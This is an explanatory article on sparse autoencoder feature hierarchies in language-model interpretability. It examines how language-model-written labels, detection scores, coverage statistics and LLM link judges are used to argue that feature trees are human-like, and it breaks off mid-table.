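# Circularity in using language-model-written explanations to judge whether feature hierarchies are human-like

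## Feature trees, written labels and three claims about them

When a language model reads text, each of its layers turns every word into a long list of numbers, called the layer's activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few "features", each of which ideally responds to one recognisable thing, such as dates or company names. A single SAE can have tens of thousands of features, too many to browse as a flat list, so several research groups now arrange them in trees that run from broad to specific. Researchers also use other language models for much of the checking. One model describes each feature, another grades the description, and sometimes a third decides whether a child feature belongs under its parent.

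The resulting trees often look sensible, and some researchers take this as a sign that the model under study divides up the world roughly as people do. That inference may be circular, because the language models that describe and approve the features have learned from human writing and may be supplying the human categories. To judge this objection, we need to know what features, trees and labels are, and the different things "human-like" can mean when applied to a tree.

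### What a sparse autoencoder does

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write the idea as an approximate sum:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + fₙ(x)·dₙ

Here x is the list of activations for one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Each dᵢ is a direction in the space of activations and stays the same for every text. The number fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i on this token. It is never negative, and for most features it is zero. The term b is a constant offset. The activations on a token are roughly b plus a few of the directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its strength.

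The SAE computes each amount from the activations themselves:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ·(x − b) + cᵢ)

The wᵢ and cᵢ are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. Training penalizes both the difference between the sum and the real x and the total of all the fᵢ(x). The second penalty drives most features to zero. Neither penalty rewards a feature for making sense to a person, though many features do make sense. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features.

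A feature counts as active on a token when fᵢ(x) > 0, and as active on a text when it is active on at least one of the text's tokens. This threshold includes very weak activations as well as strong ones.

Features get written labels only after training. A person or a language model collects texts on which a feature is strongly active, looks for what they have in common and writes a short label, such as "days of the week". With tens of thousands of features, the labeller is usually a language model, known as the explainer.

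### From feature splitting to feature trees

Feature trees build on feature splitting, in which one feature in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues found this when they trained dictionaries of increasing size on the same layer. With 512 features, the dictionary had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096, it had three: one responded mainly to letters, one mainly to digits, and one to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. With 16,384, it had many more. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives a more familiar example, in which a feature for punctuation marks splits into separate features for commas, periods and question marks.

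Bricken and colleagues noticed that features can merge as well as split from one level to the next, so the pattern of refinement is more complicated than the family tree that splitting suggests. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a further problem, "over-splitting", in which a simple yes-or-no feature breaks into many smaller ones with no clear interpretation.

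The easiest way to get a tree is to train several SAEs of different sizes separately and then match their features, which gives a post-hoc tree. Other designs build some hierarchy into the training. The Matryoshka SAE of Bussmann and colleagues has one dictionary in which the first 2,048 features must reconstruct the activations on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. This pushes the early features to be broad, but no feature has a designated parent. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) makes the links explicit by running a lower-level SAE only when its high-level feature is active, on the reasoning that whatever encodes "corgi" must also encode "dog". *Tree SAE*, by Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), also keeps a child feature inactive whenever its parent is inactive, and moves unused children to new parents during training.

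A tree from Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, makes a convenient running example. They trained four SAEs together, with 2,048 to 16,384 features each, on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Each finer feature attached itself to the coarser one it most resembled. One of the trees covers time:

- Time in general (#1902)
  - Daily timescale (#2357)
    - "Today" and "tonight" (#10732)
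    - "Day" (#11382)
    - Parts of a day, such as morning, afternoon, a.m. and p.m. (#13334)
  - Longer timescales (#3864)
    - Adverbs (#8273)
    - Specific units such as "week" (#11760)

The SAE produces only numbered features and the links between them. Luo and colleagues describe the labels in a companion diagram as human-annotated, and presumably people wrote these labels too. They also warn that the labels oversimplify what the features respond to, and that some contexts may contain counter-examples.

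The tree first divides features by length of time, but the longer branch then divides into a part of speech and units of measurement. A morning is part of a day, not really a kind of "daily timescale". Since each feature can have at most one parent, a feature for "today" can go with the daily words or the adverbs, but not both. The tree may still be a good summary of what the model does, but it is not clear what readers are agreeing to when they find it natural.

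### Feature absorption

Suppose an SAE has a feature for female names, active on "Mary", "Jane", "Sarah" and "Lily", and a larger dictionary adds a second feature that responds to "Lily" alone. The general feature may then stop activating on "Lily", even though Lily is a female name, and become a feature for all female names except Lily. This is called feature absorption. Bussmann and colleagues found a case in a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 features, one was active on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". Its counterpart in a dictionary of 1,000 features was not active on "Lily" or "Sue", each of which now had its own feature.

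Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, coined the term and traced the effect to the pressure for sparsity. Suppose u is the direction for "female name" and v is the direction for whatever is peculiar to "Lily", both of length 1 and at right angles, so that the activations on "Lily" contain u + v. A dictionary that stores u and v separately needs two active features with a total strength of 2. A dictionary that stores u and the combination u + v, scaled to length 1, can represent "Lily" with the combined feature alone, at a strength of about 1.41 (the square root of 2). Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the second incurs a smaller sparsity penalty, so training favours it.

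Chanin and colleagues checked this on artificial data with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when one feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the SAE's version of the general feature stopped responding whenever the specific one was present. They also found absorption in every one of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested.

The label doesn't show any of this. An explainer works from texts on which the feature is active, and for the damaged feature those texts still contain Mary, Jane and Sarah, so "female names" is the natural label. The fault is in texts where the feature fails to activate, and an explainer given only active examples never receives those. Chanin and colleagues call the result an "interpretability illusion". Their main example is a Gemma 2 2B feature for words that start with S. It detects these words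 well overall, with an F1 score of 0.81 (a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms, where 1 is perfect), but it doesn't activate on the word "short".

Better training greatly reduces absorption. On a test using the first letters of words, Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.05 for their Matryoshka SAE, against 0.49 for a standard design with the same average number of active features.

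### Three claims about a tree

Someone who calls the "time" tree meaningful may be making any of these claims:

1. Each node can be described in words.
2. Each child is a special case of its parent.
3. The tree follows human categories.

It is easy to slide from one to the next, but they need different evidence.

The claim that a node can be described is a claim about prediction. If someone given the label "daily timescale" can accurately guess where feature #2357 will be active in new texts, the label describes the feature. In automated work, another language model, the scorer, does the guessing. The choice of texts matters, since a test for "female names" that never includes "Lily" cannot show that the feature misses that name. A feature can also pass such a test without matching a category people already have. Bricken and colleagues could describe their third base64 feature precisely,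 and they confirmed the description by decoding the strings, but its existence surprised them. Few people already have a category for base64 strings that decode to readable text.

The claim that a child is a special case of its parent concerns a pair of features, and the usual evidence for it is activation coverage:

coverage = (inputs on which parent and child are both active) ÷ (inputs on which the child is active)

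If "day" is a special case of "daily timescale", the parent should be active whenever the child is, and coverage should be close to 1. Chanin and colleagues define a feature hierarchy this way. Real trees do not fully meet this definition, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that an active child in their trees does not guarantee an active parent.

Coverage can link unrelated concepts and miss links between related ones. Cao and colleagues examined a different time feature, from an SAE trained on the older model GPT-2 small, which responds to words such as "today" and "morning". They found three children for it using coverage. Two were narrower time features. The third responded to "Republican" and "Democrat", and its coverage was perfect because the parent was faintly active on those words and faint activations count. Absorption causes the opposite error. A "Lily" feature has a coverage of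 zero under a "female names" feature that does not activate on Lily, although Lily is clearly a female name. Cao and colleagues call coverage necessary but insufficient. That seems right for links between features as the SAE learned them, but a failure of coverage does not show that the two concepts are unrelated.

So the evidence has to include what the two features respond to, as well as when they respond. This matters even more for architectures that silence a child whenever its parent is silent, because they guarantee full coverage by design. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, tested one SAE with built-in links on images and found children that were more abstract than their parents or had no clear interpretation. Their criteria for a good hierarchy include that its nodes be understandable, that children be more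 specific than their parents, and that a parent be active whenever its child is. They define "more specific" broadly. A tennis racket may sit under tennis as one aspect of it, so parts and aspects can qualify as well as kinds, and the morning can stay in the "time" tree.

The claim about human categories is partly a claim about people, so evidence for it has to come from people. Testing it requires an independent criterion, meaning a measure of how people categorise that does not depend on the labels or model judgements under test. For instance, researchers could ask people who have never seen the tree to sort time words into groups, then compare those groups with the tree's branches. Time words also fall naturally into past, present and future, or into moments and durations. A tree based on any of these divisions could have readable labels and well-behaved links, so those two properties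 cannot show which division people use.

Grandien and colleagues give examples of the gap. One of their image trees places angels under birds, probably because of the wings and feathers. Another has a "pool" node that covers swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. The underlying image model learned from pictures paired with text, and the three seem to be grouped because they share a word. The method that built the trees links features by how often they are active together, and these nodes are easy to name, but few people would count an angel as a bird. Grandien and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics do not fully capture whether a hierarchy is meaningful to humans, and Bussmann and colleagues leave the human interpretability of their features to future work.

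Luo and colleagues go further, describing the split between daily and longer timescales as "aligned with human cognition" and saying that their trees consistently match human intuition. They offer as evidence example trees, statistics on how often parents and children are active together, and a language model's yes-or-no verdicts on parent-child pairs, none of which measures how people sort time words.

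The claim matters because of how people hope to use the trees. Luo and colleagues present them as a foundation for safety auditing, which means checking a model's internals for signs of trouble, and for steering, which means changing its behaviour by turning features up or down. Grandien and colleagues point out that steering with a flat dictionary can require finding and adjusting many features at once. A hierarchy lets the user adjust a whole branch instead, but this works as intended only if the branch contains what the user thinks it contains. Turning down "birds" in the image tree could turn down angels too. Similarly, an auditor who watches a branch labelled "deception" needs it to cover what people call deception, including any half-truths that the tree places under another node. A researcher who only wants to know how a model divides things up doesn't need the tree to match human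 categories, and might find a mismatch more interesting.

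## Scoring the label of a single feature

The claim that a node can be described in words is the easiest of the three to test on a large scale, because language models can do nearly all the work. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, trace the standard procedure to Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, who proposed it in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023) for neurons, the individual units of a model. SAE researchers then adopted it. It runs as follows:

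1. Researchers run a large collection of texts through the language model and the SAE, and record where the feature is active.
2. The explainer receives a sample of the activating texts, with the active tokens marked, and writes a label.
3. The scorer receives the label and a new set of texts without any marks, and predicts where the feature is active.
4. A program compares these predictions with the feature's real activations and computes a score.

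An explainer given only the strongest activations may describe those well but miss what the weaker ones have in common. SAEBench (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used set of SAE tests, therefore includes both strong and weaker activations. According to Luo and colleagues, the explainer gets the 10 texts with the highest activations and 5 more drawn at random, with stronger activations more likely to be picked. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) sample more broadly, with up to 10 top texts and 5 from each quarter of the range of activations.

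The scorer's texts must not include the explainer's examples, because a label that merely listed the contents of those examples would score perfectly on them and badly on anything else. Delisle and Tan even take the two sets of texts from different articles.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills and colleagues had the scorer predict how strongly a neuron would respond to every token, which is known as simulation scoring. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues applied the method to SAE features later the same year, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations:

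r = Σ(sₜ − s̄)(aₜ − ā) / √( Σ(sₜ − s̄)² · Σ(aₜ − ā)² )

Here sₜ is the predicted activation on token t, aₜ is the real one, s̄ and ā are their averages, and the sums run over all tokens in the test. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and a score near 0 means they barely track them.

In an invented example, a feature responds to "today" and "tonight". In the sentence "See you tonight, not next week", where each of the six words counts as one token, the feature is active only on "tonight". A scorer given the right label predicts activity only on "tonight", so the correlation between predicted and actual activity is r = 1. A scorer given the label "words about time" predicts equal activity on "tonight" and "week", so r is about 0.63.

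Predicting a number for every token is expensive. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open-source tools for this work, estimated in 2024 that interpreting 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $200,000 with earlier methods. Its own pipeline would cost $1,300 or $8,500, depending on which language model it used. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced five cheaper ways to score a label.

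One of these is detection scoring, and the SAEBench test is a version of it. The scorer reads the label and a shuffled set of texts, some of which activate the feature, and says which ones do:

accuracy = (texts on which the scorer's answer is right) ÷ (all texts in the test)

Fuzzing is a closely related method that works on tokens. The scorer sees a text with some tokens marked and judges whether the feature is active on those tokens. This makes it harder for the scorer to succeed just by recognising the text's general topic.

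Detection takes less compute, but it treats a feature as simply on or off, so a label can get full marks even if it leaves out how strongly the feature activates. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) describes a much stricter test, in which researchers replace the SAE's real activations with predicted ones while the language model is running and check whether the model still works properly. Paulo and Belrose tried this in 2025, with mostly negative results.

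Accuracy also depends on the proportion of activating texts in the test. If a test contained 4 activating texts and 10 others, a scorer that answered "no" every time would get 10 of the 14 right, an accuracy of 0.71, without reading the label. A score of 0.8 on such a test would be only about 0.09 higher.

### The part that is not circular

In all these tests, the right answers come from the feature. Whether "today and tonight" (#10732) is active on a sentence depends only on Gemma 2 2B's activations and the SAE. The explainer and the scorer may share human assumptions about time, but a label based on those assumptions will score badly if the feature doesn't fit them.

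Real activations can therefore show that a natural-sounding label is wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature labeled "third-person singular verbs", a standard grammatical category. A language model wrote new texts to fit the label, but the feature did not activate on them. It responded instead to the word "Hates" in film titles. Another language model, asked only whether the label was a reasonable summary of the examples, might well have approved it.

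The explainer and scorer do affect the score in other ways. A feature with a clear pattern can score poorly because the explainer missed the pattern or because the scorer misapplied a good label. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* objects to label-based scores partly because they mix the quality of the label and the prompts with the interpretability of the feature.

Delisle and Tan had two language models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small 24B, take turns as explainer and scorer. Their score is the chance that the scorer rates a random text that activates the feature above a random text that doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the 100 GPT-2 features whose removal most damaged the model's predictions, the score was 0.470 when Qwen wrote the labels and Mistral scored them, and 0.665 for the same features when the roles were reversed.

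So a low score is ambiguous. A high score is better evidence, because it is hard to predict real activations consistently from an unrelated label. But it shows only that the label separates the activating texts in the test from the others, so its strength as evidence depends a good deal on what those other texts are.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, but the labels follow the "time" tree. Suppose we test labels for the "today and tonight" feature on 10 short texts that activate it, 6 with "today" and 4 with "tonight", and on 10 random texts that don't. One of the random texts mentions "last year". We also assume that the scorer applies every label correctly.

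The correct label gets 20 out of 20. The label from the root of the tree, "words about time", gets 19. It fits all 10 activating texts, and the scorer's only mistake is on "last year". The label of the feature's immediate parent, which covers days and parts of days, also gets 20.

Now we replace the random texts with 5 about mornings and 5 about weeks, none of which contains "today" or "tonight". The correct label still gets 20 out of 20. "Words about time" now fits every text in the test, so the scorer answers "yes" each time and gets 10 out of 20, the score expected from guessing.

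| Label given to the scorer | With random texts | With texts about mornings and weeks |
|---|---|---|
| The word "tonight" | 14/20 | 14/20 |
| The words "today" and "tonight" (correct) | 20/20 | 20/20 |
| Words for days and parts of days | 20/20 | 15/20 |
| Words about time | 19/20 | 10/20 |

A short formula shows what is going on. Let r now stand for the share of activating texts that fit the label, and q for the share of inactive texts that fit it. With equal numbers of each and a perfect scorer,

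accuracy = (r + 1 − q) / 2

A label that is too narrow lowers r. Every detection test includes activating texts, so this mistake usually shows, as it does for "tonight". A label that is too broad leaves r at 1 and can lose points only through q. With random texts, q is roughly how often the label's category appears in ordinary writing. Time comes up fairly often, and the broad label would have lost more than one point if the texts had been longer. Computer programming comes up much less often, so the label "programming" could lose almost nothing on a feature that responds to a single programming language.

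Scoring against random texts cannot show which level of a tree a feature belongs to. It can rule out a label that is too specific, but one that is too general may score as well as the right one. Because each feature is scored separately, a parent and its child can both be labeled "words about time" and both score high, even though that label doesn't describe what makes the child more specific.

### Testing labels on near misses

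EleutherAI noted in 2024 that random counterexamples are a weak test of whether a label is too broad. The obvious remedy is to use texts that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. Feature splitting often gives a feature close neighbours, so EleutherAI also took counterexamples from texts that activate those neighbours.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, try to prove a label wrong by searching for "close negatives", sentences that are similar to the activating ones but leave the feature inactive. They report that automatic labels tend to be too broad and that testing with close negatives exposes biases in existing methods. They also had the explainer revise its label over several rounds and let it give the label separate components when a feature responds to more than one thing. Both changes improved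 the labels, which suggests that at least some of the excess breadth comes from the explainer and not from the features.

Delisle and Tan measured how much the choice of inactive texts affects the score. For each feature they used up to 50 activating texts and two sets of up to 50 inactive ones. One set was random, and the other contained texts that activated a different feature with a similar direction in activation space (the dᵢ of the SAE formula). For 100 randomly chosen Gemma 2 2B features labeled by Qwen, the score fell from 0.832 with the random texts to 0.708 with the harder ones. This reduced the margin over guessing, which scores 0.5, by more than a third.

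Scores dropped in all eight language models tested this way, by 0.08 to 0.16. When Mistral wrote the labels and Qwen scored them, scores again dropped in every model, but by less, 0.04 to 0.10. Some of the drop could come from the scorer making more mistakes on difficult texts, even with a good label. The SAEs in this experiment also had no tree, so the neighbouring features were not necessarily like parents or siblings. But a tree has to distinguish between neighbours of this sort, and scoring labels against random texts overstates how well the labels do so.

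Researchers can also test a label by having a language model write new texts from it and checking whether they activate the feature. This is how *SAEExplainer* caught the "Hates" feature. In its other example, the label was too broad. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE features and their labels, described a feature as responding to web development instructions, but texts written from that label produced no activation. According to *SAEExplainer*, the feature responds to the programming language Dart.

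Testing a label by writing texts from it has the opposite weakness to scoring it against random texts. If the label is "the word 'tonight'", every text written from it will activate the "today and tonight" feature, so the test won't show that the label omits "today". The two tests work better together than either alone.

*SAEExplainer* uses these two cases to promote its own labelling method, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is. *Automating interpretability with agents* gives a rough idea. In a manual check of the labels for the first 50 features of a Gemma 2 SAE, 19 (38%) failed. Some of these were too broad or too narrow, but others failed for different reasons, such as being wrong or being correct but unreadable. The labels came from Delphi, EleutherAI's labelling tool, which scores them by detection and fuzzing.

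### Features that miss cases

In the Dart example, a text could fit the label without activating the feature because the label was too broad. The same mismatch can also come from a flaw in the feature, as when absorption stops a "female names" feature from activating on "Lily".

Detection scoring rarely exposes such gaps, because "Lily" would appear in the test only if one of the random inactive texts happened to contain it. The scorer would then answer "yes", and the label would lose a point because of a gap in the feature.

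Tian and colleagues tested for these gaps without using labels, so that a bad label could not be mistaken for a bad feature. They collected 15 activating texts per feature, in the same way as SAEBench, and trimmed each to the active token and the 10 tokens on either side. They then showed these texts to OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and asked it for 10 new ones of the same kind. For a feature that responds to "watermelon", the model writes new sentences about watermelons. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new texts that activate it.

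Tian and colleagues also tried adding automatic labels to the prompt, but this made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. After reading some of the texts, they attributed this to labels that were sometimes too general and imprecise. That fits what Ma and colleagues found with a different method.

The main experiment used an SAE with about a million features, trained on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Tian and colleagues drew 10,000 features at random and kept the 2,061 that were active often enough to supply 15 examples and still responded when the examples were cut short. Of these, 1,347 had a label score of at least 0.9 on the SAEBench test. Yet 82 of the 1,347 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those on at most a fifth. Human raters compared a sample of the failed texts with real activating ones and found most of the failed texts indistinguishable from them.

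Eighty-two out of 1,347 is about 6%, so most features with a high score also passed this test. But that figure covers only the features left after the selection, which removed about four-fifths of them and, as Tian and colleagues acknowledge, may have favoured simple ones. Across all 2,061 features, the correlation between label score and sensitivity was only 0.24. Some features had low label scores but high sensitivity. Most of these looked interpretable on inspection, and Tian and colleagues attribute the mismatch to noise in the automated scores.

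The test can make a specific feature look insensitive, because GPT-4.1-mini has to infer what the 15 examples have in common, and the feature may respond to something narrower. The human ratings help with this, though people might well infer the same thing. The experiment does show that a feature can have a label score above 0.9 and still miss many texts people would expect it to cover. Such gaps are a particular problem in a parent feature, which is supposed to cover everything its children do.

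Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity falls as dictionaries get larger, in seven kinds of SAE. Feature trees usually take their lower levels from larger dictionaries, so the most specific features may be the least sensitive. Label scores, however, tend to rise with dictionary size.

### Scores with and without a tree

Luo and colleagues ran the SAEBench label test on all four levels of their tree and on four ordinary SAEs of the same sizes, which they had trained independently. The average scores were:

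| Features in the SAE | Trained together as a tree | Trained independently |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.807 | 0.813 |
| 4,096 | 0.814 | 0.829 |
| 8,192 | 0.859 | 0.854 |
| 16,384 | 0.869 | 0.861 |

The independent SAEs score slightly higher at the two smaller sizes, and the tree scores slightly higher at the two larger ones. No gap is bigger than 0.015, and over all four sizes the tree averages 0.837 and the independent SAEs 0.839. Luo and colleagues reasonably conclude that building in a hierarchy does not make the features worse. But the scores are not evidence that the hierarchy is good, since features trained without one score about as well. The tree and the independent SAEs do differ clearly when Luo and colleagues test the links between features.

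Scores rise with size in both columns, but the random texts may explain part of the rise. Finer features tend to respond to rarer things, and a careless label for something rare seldom fits a random text, so carelessness lowers the score less. The rise alone therefore doesn't show that the finer levels of the tree are more natural.

One of their results does connect label scores with the shape of the tree. Top-level features with several children scored 2.49% higher on average than those with a single child, which they say is about as much as standard SAEs gain from a dictionary four times the size. They treat this as preliminary evidence that branching may hint at how clear a feature's meaning is. Even if the pattern holds up, it concerns how easily the top-level feature can be described, and a feature with a very clear label can still have several children that don't belong to it.

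The scores also don't measure whether the labels in the published "time" tree are accurate. SAEBench grades labels that a language model writes during the test, whereas humans annotated the diagram with "daily timescale" and "longer timescales". The calculation also doesn't use the links between features. If every child in the finished tree were moved to a randomly chosen parent, so that "today and tonight" ended up under taxes and fees, every feature would keep the same activations, label and score.

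## Testing the links between parent and child features

Any test that examines parent and child together should give a much worse result when every child is moved to a random parent. Researchers have tested links by counting how often two features are active at the same time, comparing the directions the SAE learned for them, asking a language model, and reading examples. How strongly a good result supports the links depends partly on how the tree got them, because training can reward the same property that the test later measures.

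### How a tree learns its links

Luo and colleagues train their four SAEs by alternating between two steps. One step adjusts the features while keeping the links fixed, and the other updates the links.

In the step that adjusts features, each SAE learns to reconstruct the activations as usual, with two additions that align parents with their children. A constraint loss penalizes mismatches between a parent and its children. Training also randomly replaces parents with their children, which favors children that together perform the same function as their parent.

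To redraw the links, the program attaches each finer feature to the coarser feature with the most similar encoder weights (the wᵢ in the SAE formula). Features with similar weights respond to similar activations. A feature that doesn't closely resemble any coarser feature is left without a parent. Luo and colleagues also tried comparing features by their directions or by how often they were active together, and the choice made almost no difference to how well parents and children matched.

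The baseline is a post-hoc tree built from SAEs of the same sizes with the same linking rule, so the comparison measures what joint training adds.

### Counting shared activations

Luo and colleagues report activation coverage, averaged over all the links in a tree. Another of their measures, the Hamming distance, counts the tokens that break the rule that a parent is active exactly when at least one of its children is. For example, a token counts if it is "yesterday" and the "daily timescale" feature is active on it but none of that feature's children are, or if the child feature "day" is active on it but "daily timescale" is not.

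| Model and layer | Coverage, joint training | Coverage, post-hoc tree | Hamming distance, joint training | Hamming distance, post-hoc tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 6 | 0.752 | 0.651 | 23.2 | 34.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | 0.769 | 0.662 | 21.3 | 36.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.800 | 0.729 | 19.4 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | 0.347 | 0.309 | 28.7 | 46.4 |

The Hamming distance is probably the number of mismatched parents per token, since it grows when the SAEs use more active features.

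Joint training helps in every row. On layer 13 of Gemma, the average child is active without its parent 23% of the time, compared with 34% in the post-hoc tree. Most of the improvement comes from the constraint loss. Removing that loss raises the Hamming distance on that layer from 21.3 to 29.7, while removing the random substitution raises it only to 22.2.

However, the constraint loss penalizes much the same kind of mismatch that these statistics count, and the post-hoc tree was built without that penalty. A better score on separate test texts shows that the training worked, but it is weaker evidence that the language model itself organises these concepts as a hierarchy.

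Comparing coverage with chance is a better test of whether the links are arbitrary. About 50 of the 2,048 top-level features are active on each token of Gemma's layer 13, so the average top-level feature is active on roughly 2.4% of tokens. If parents and children were active independently, coverage at that level would be around 0.024. Even the post-hoc tree's coverage is far higher, so its links clearly connect features that tend to occur together. Joint training strengthens this existing pattern.

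The averages don't show how coverage varies between children. A coverage of 0.769 could mean that every child has an active parent about three-quarters of the time, in which case no link would fit the definition of a special case exactly. It could also mean that about three-quarters of the children always have an active parent and the rest never do, in which case most links would fit exactly.

The Qwen3-4B result fits that definition less well. Its coverage is presumably well above chance too, but when the average child is active, its parent is inactive about 65% of the time. Luo and colleagues present this experiment as evidence that their method works across models, and their method does beat the post-hoc tree on Qwen. But as measured by coverage, a typical link in the Qwen tree doesn't connect a general feature to a special case of it. They acknowledge that some misalignment persists and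 say it is unclear whether the method is at fault or some activations are not hierarchical.

Luo and colleagues also plot the activations that trigger various features, reduced to two dimensions. Features with the same parent form neighbouring clusters, while a feature from a distant branch sits apart. They take this as a sign that the hierarchy exists in the language model's activations and is not just a constraint they imposed. But the linking rule could produce the same picture. Features share a parent because their encoder weights resemble that parent's, so the activations they respond to should lie fairly close together in any tree built this way.

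### A language model as link judge

Because coverage doesn't measure what the features respond to, Luo and colleagues also use the language model Qwen3-Max as a link judge. They draw 5,000 parent-child pairs at random from the tree. For each feature, they collect 15 texts, chosen in the same way as for label scoring, and mark the active tokens. Qwen3-Max receives both sets of texts and answers yes or no to whether the features have a parent-child relationship, with high, medium or low confidence. The instructions define this relationship as one feature's concept being a subset or a more specific version of the other's.

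Qwen3-Max approves more links in the jointly trained tree than in the post-hoc tree. Luo and colleagues show the approval rates in a chart but don't give the numbers in the text.

Using texts instead of labels is sensible. A judge that received only the labels "daily timescale" and "day" would be comparing two phrases, and would probably approve the link even if both labels were wrong. Here a misleading label cannot affect the verdict, and the human-annotated labels in the published diagrams are not used either.

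But unlike a scorer's predictions, Qwen3-Max's judgments of links can't be checked against known correct answers in this experiment. To interpret its approvals, we would need to know how often it approves pairs that are not parent and child. A comparison with a post-hoc tree doesn't measure this, because that tree also links features by similarity and contains an unknown number of good links.

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose the judge approves 90% of true parent-child pairs, 70% of pairs that are merely about the same topic, and 5% of unrelated pairs. Two trees have the same share of true links but differ in the rest:

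| | True parent-child pairs | Same topic only | Unrelated | Approved by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree A | 40% | 50% | 10% | 72% |
| Tree B | 40% | 20% | 40% | 52% |

Tree A's approval rate is 20 percentage points higher, even though it has no more true links. The difference comes only from replacing unrelated pairs with related ones. That would be an improvement, but the approval rate seems to measure how many links are true.

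Testing random pairs as well would have shown how often Qwen3-Max approves features that have nothing in common. Testing siblings, such as "today and tonight" and "day", would have shown whether it can distinguish a special case of a feature from a feature that is only closely related. If it approved siblings almost as often as parents and children, a high approval rate for parents and children would show little more than that linked features share a topic.

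The prompt also never asks which feature is the parent. It calls them Neuron A and Neuron B and asks whether the two "have a parent-child relationship". If the tree had placed "time in general" under "today and tonight", a judge that understood both features perfectly would still have to answer yes. This is a serious omission in a test of whether children are more specific than their parents, but it is easy to fix.

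The judge can miss absorption, just as an explainer does, because it receives only texts on which each feature is active. It would probably approve "Lily" as a child of a damaged "female names" feature, even though coverage would be zero.

Luo and colleagues treat the agreement between the judge and the activation statistics as strong evidence that the hierarchy is faithful. Both tests put the jointly trained tree ahead overall, but the paper doesn't report whether the links that the judge approves are also the links with high coverage. The two tests could disagree about many individual links and still produce these results. Those disagreements would be worth examining, because in each case one of the tests is probably wrong.

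Some of the published examples would be hard for people to judge too. In a tree for writing and language, the feature "written material" has one child for documents and another for paper. A document is a kind of written material, but paper is what people write on, so it is not obvious that the link to paper meets the definition in the prompt. Despite their claim about human intuition, Luo and colleagues don't report asking people to rate links like this one. The preprint's public record lists no revisions since the original version of February 2026.

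### Comparing directions

Cao and colleagues look for a way to reject bad links without using a language model. They note that a parent can cover a child simply by being active very often, or very faintly. Feature #3098 in one of their SAEs is active so widely that it perfectly covers ten other features, yet it represents something different from all of them. The time feature that covers "Republican" and "Democrat" (#1343, with #15275 as its supposed child) has a similar problem.

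They therefore add what they call a reconstruction condition. An SAE rebuilds the activations by adding up directions, so if one feature really is a special case of another, the parent's direction should supply part of the child's concept. To check this, they first train a probe, which is a simple classifier that learns to recognise the tokens on which the child is active. The probe gives a direction p for the child's whole concept. The score for the link is then

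reconstruction score = the smaller of (d_parent · p) and (d_child · p)

where all the directions have length 1. The score is high only if both features point partly towards the concept.

In an idealised case, let u be the direction for time and v the direction for what is specific to "today", at right angles to u. The concept "today" points along u + v, scaled to length 1. If the parent stores u and the child stores v, the concept's dot product with each is about 0.71, and so is the score. The concept "Republican" is at right angles to u. The child supplies all of it and the parent none, so the score is 0 even if coverage is perfect.

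The child's encoder weights already detect its concept, but using them in place of the probe would make good and bad links look alike. Cao and colleagues show mathematically that training pushes those weights to be almost at right angles to the parent's direction, even for a good pair.

Reconstruction is not enough by itself either. Cao and colleagues give the example of a feature for "Monday" (#7487). A feature for numerical prefixes, which is active on "Mon" and "Poly", ranks second among all features in how well it matches the Monday probe, and the time feature ranks third. Reconstruction alone would therefore place "Monday" under prefixes because of its first three letters. Cao and colleagues require both conditions because they conclude that a parent must be general enough to cover the child and specific enough to share its meaning.

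For the large-scale test, they use ranks instead of a minimum score. They sample 100 parent features from the more active half of each SAE, find candidate children, and train a probe for each child. A pair passes if both the parent and the child are among the five features that best match the probe. The main experiment uses SAEs with about 24,500 features, trained on a layer of GPT-2 small. Their own design, Tree SAE, has substantially more passing pairs than the three other designs they tested, including the Matryoshka SAE. Its built-in links also do slightly better than links found afterwards by matching the features' activity.

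Here too, training favours the property that the test measures. An ordinary SAE only has to get the complete sum right. Tree SAE also has to reconstruct the activations from its upper levels alone, so it pays a penalty if a parent contributes nothing. With parent and child at right angles, their simplified analysis gives these errors:

| How the pair represents the child's concept | Parent's match with the concept | Child's match with the concept | Error in ordinary training | Error in Tree SAE training |
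|---|---|---|---|---|
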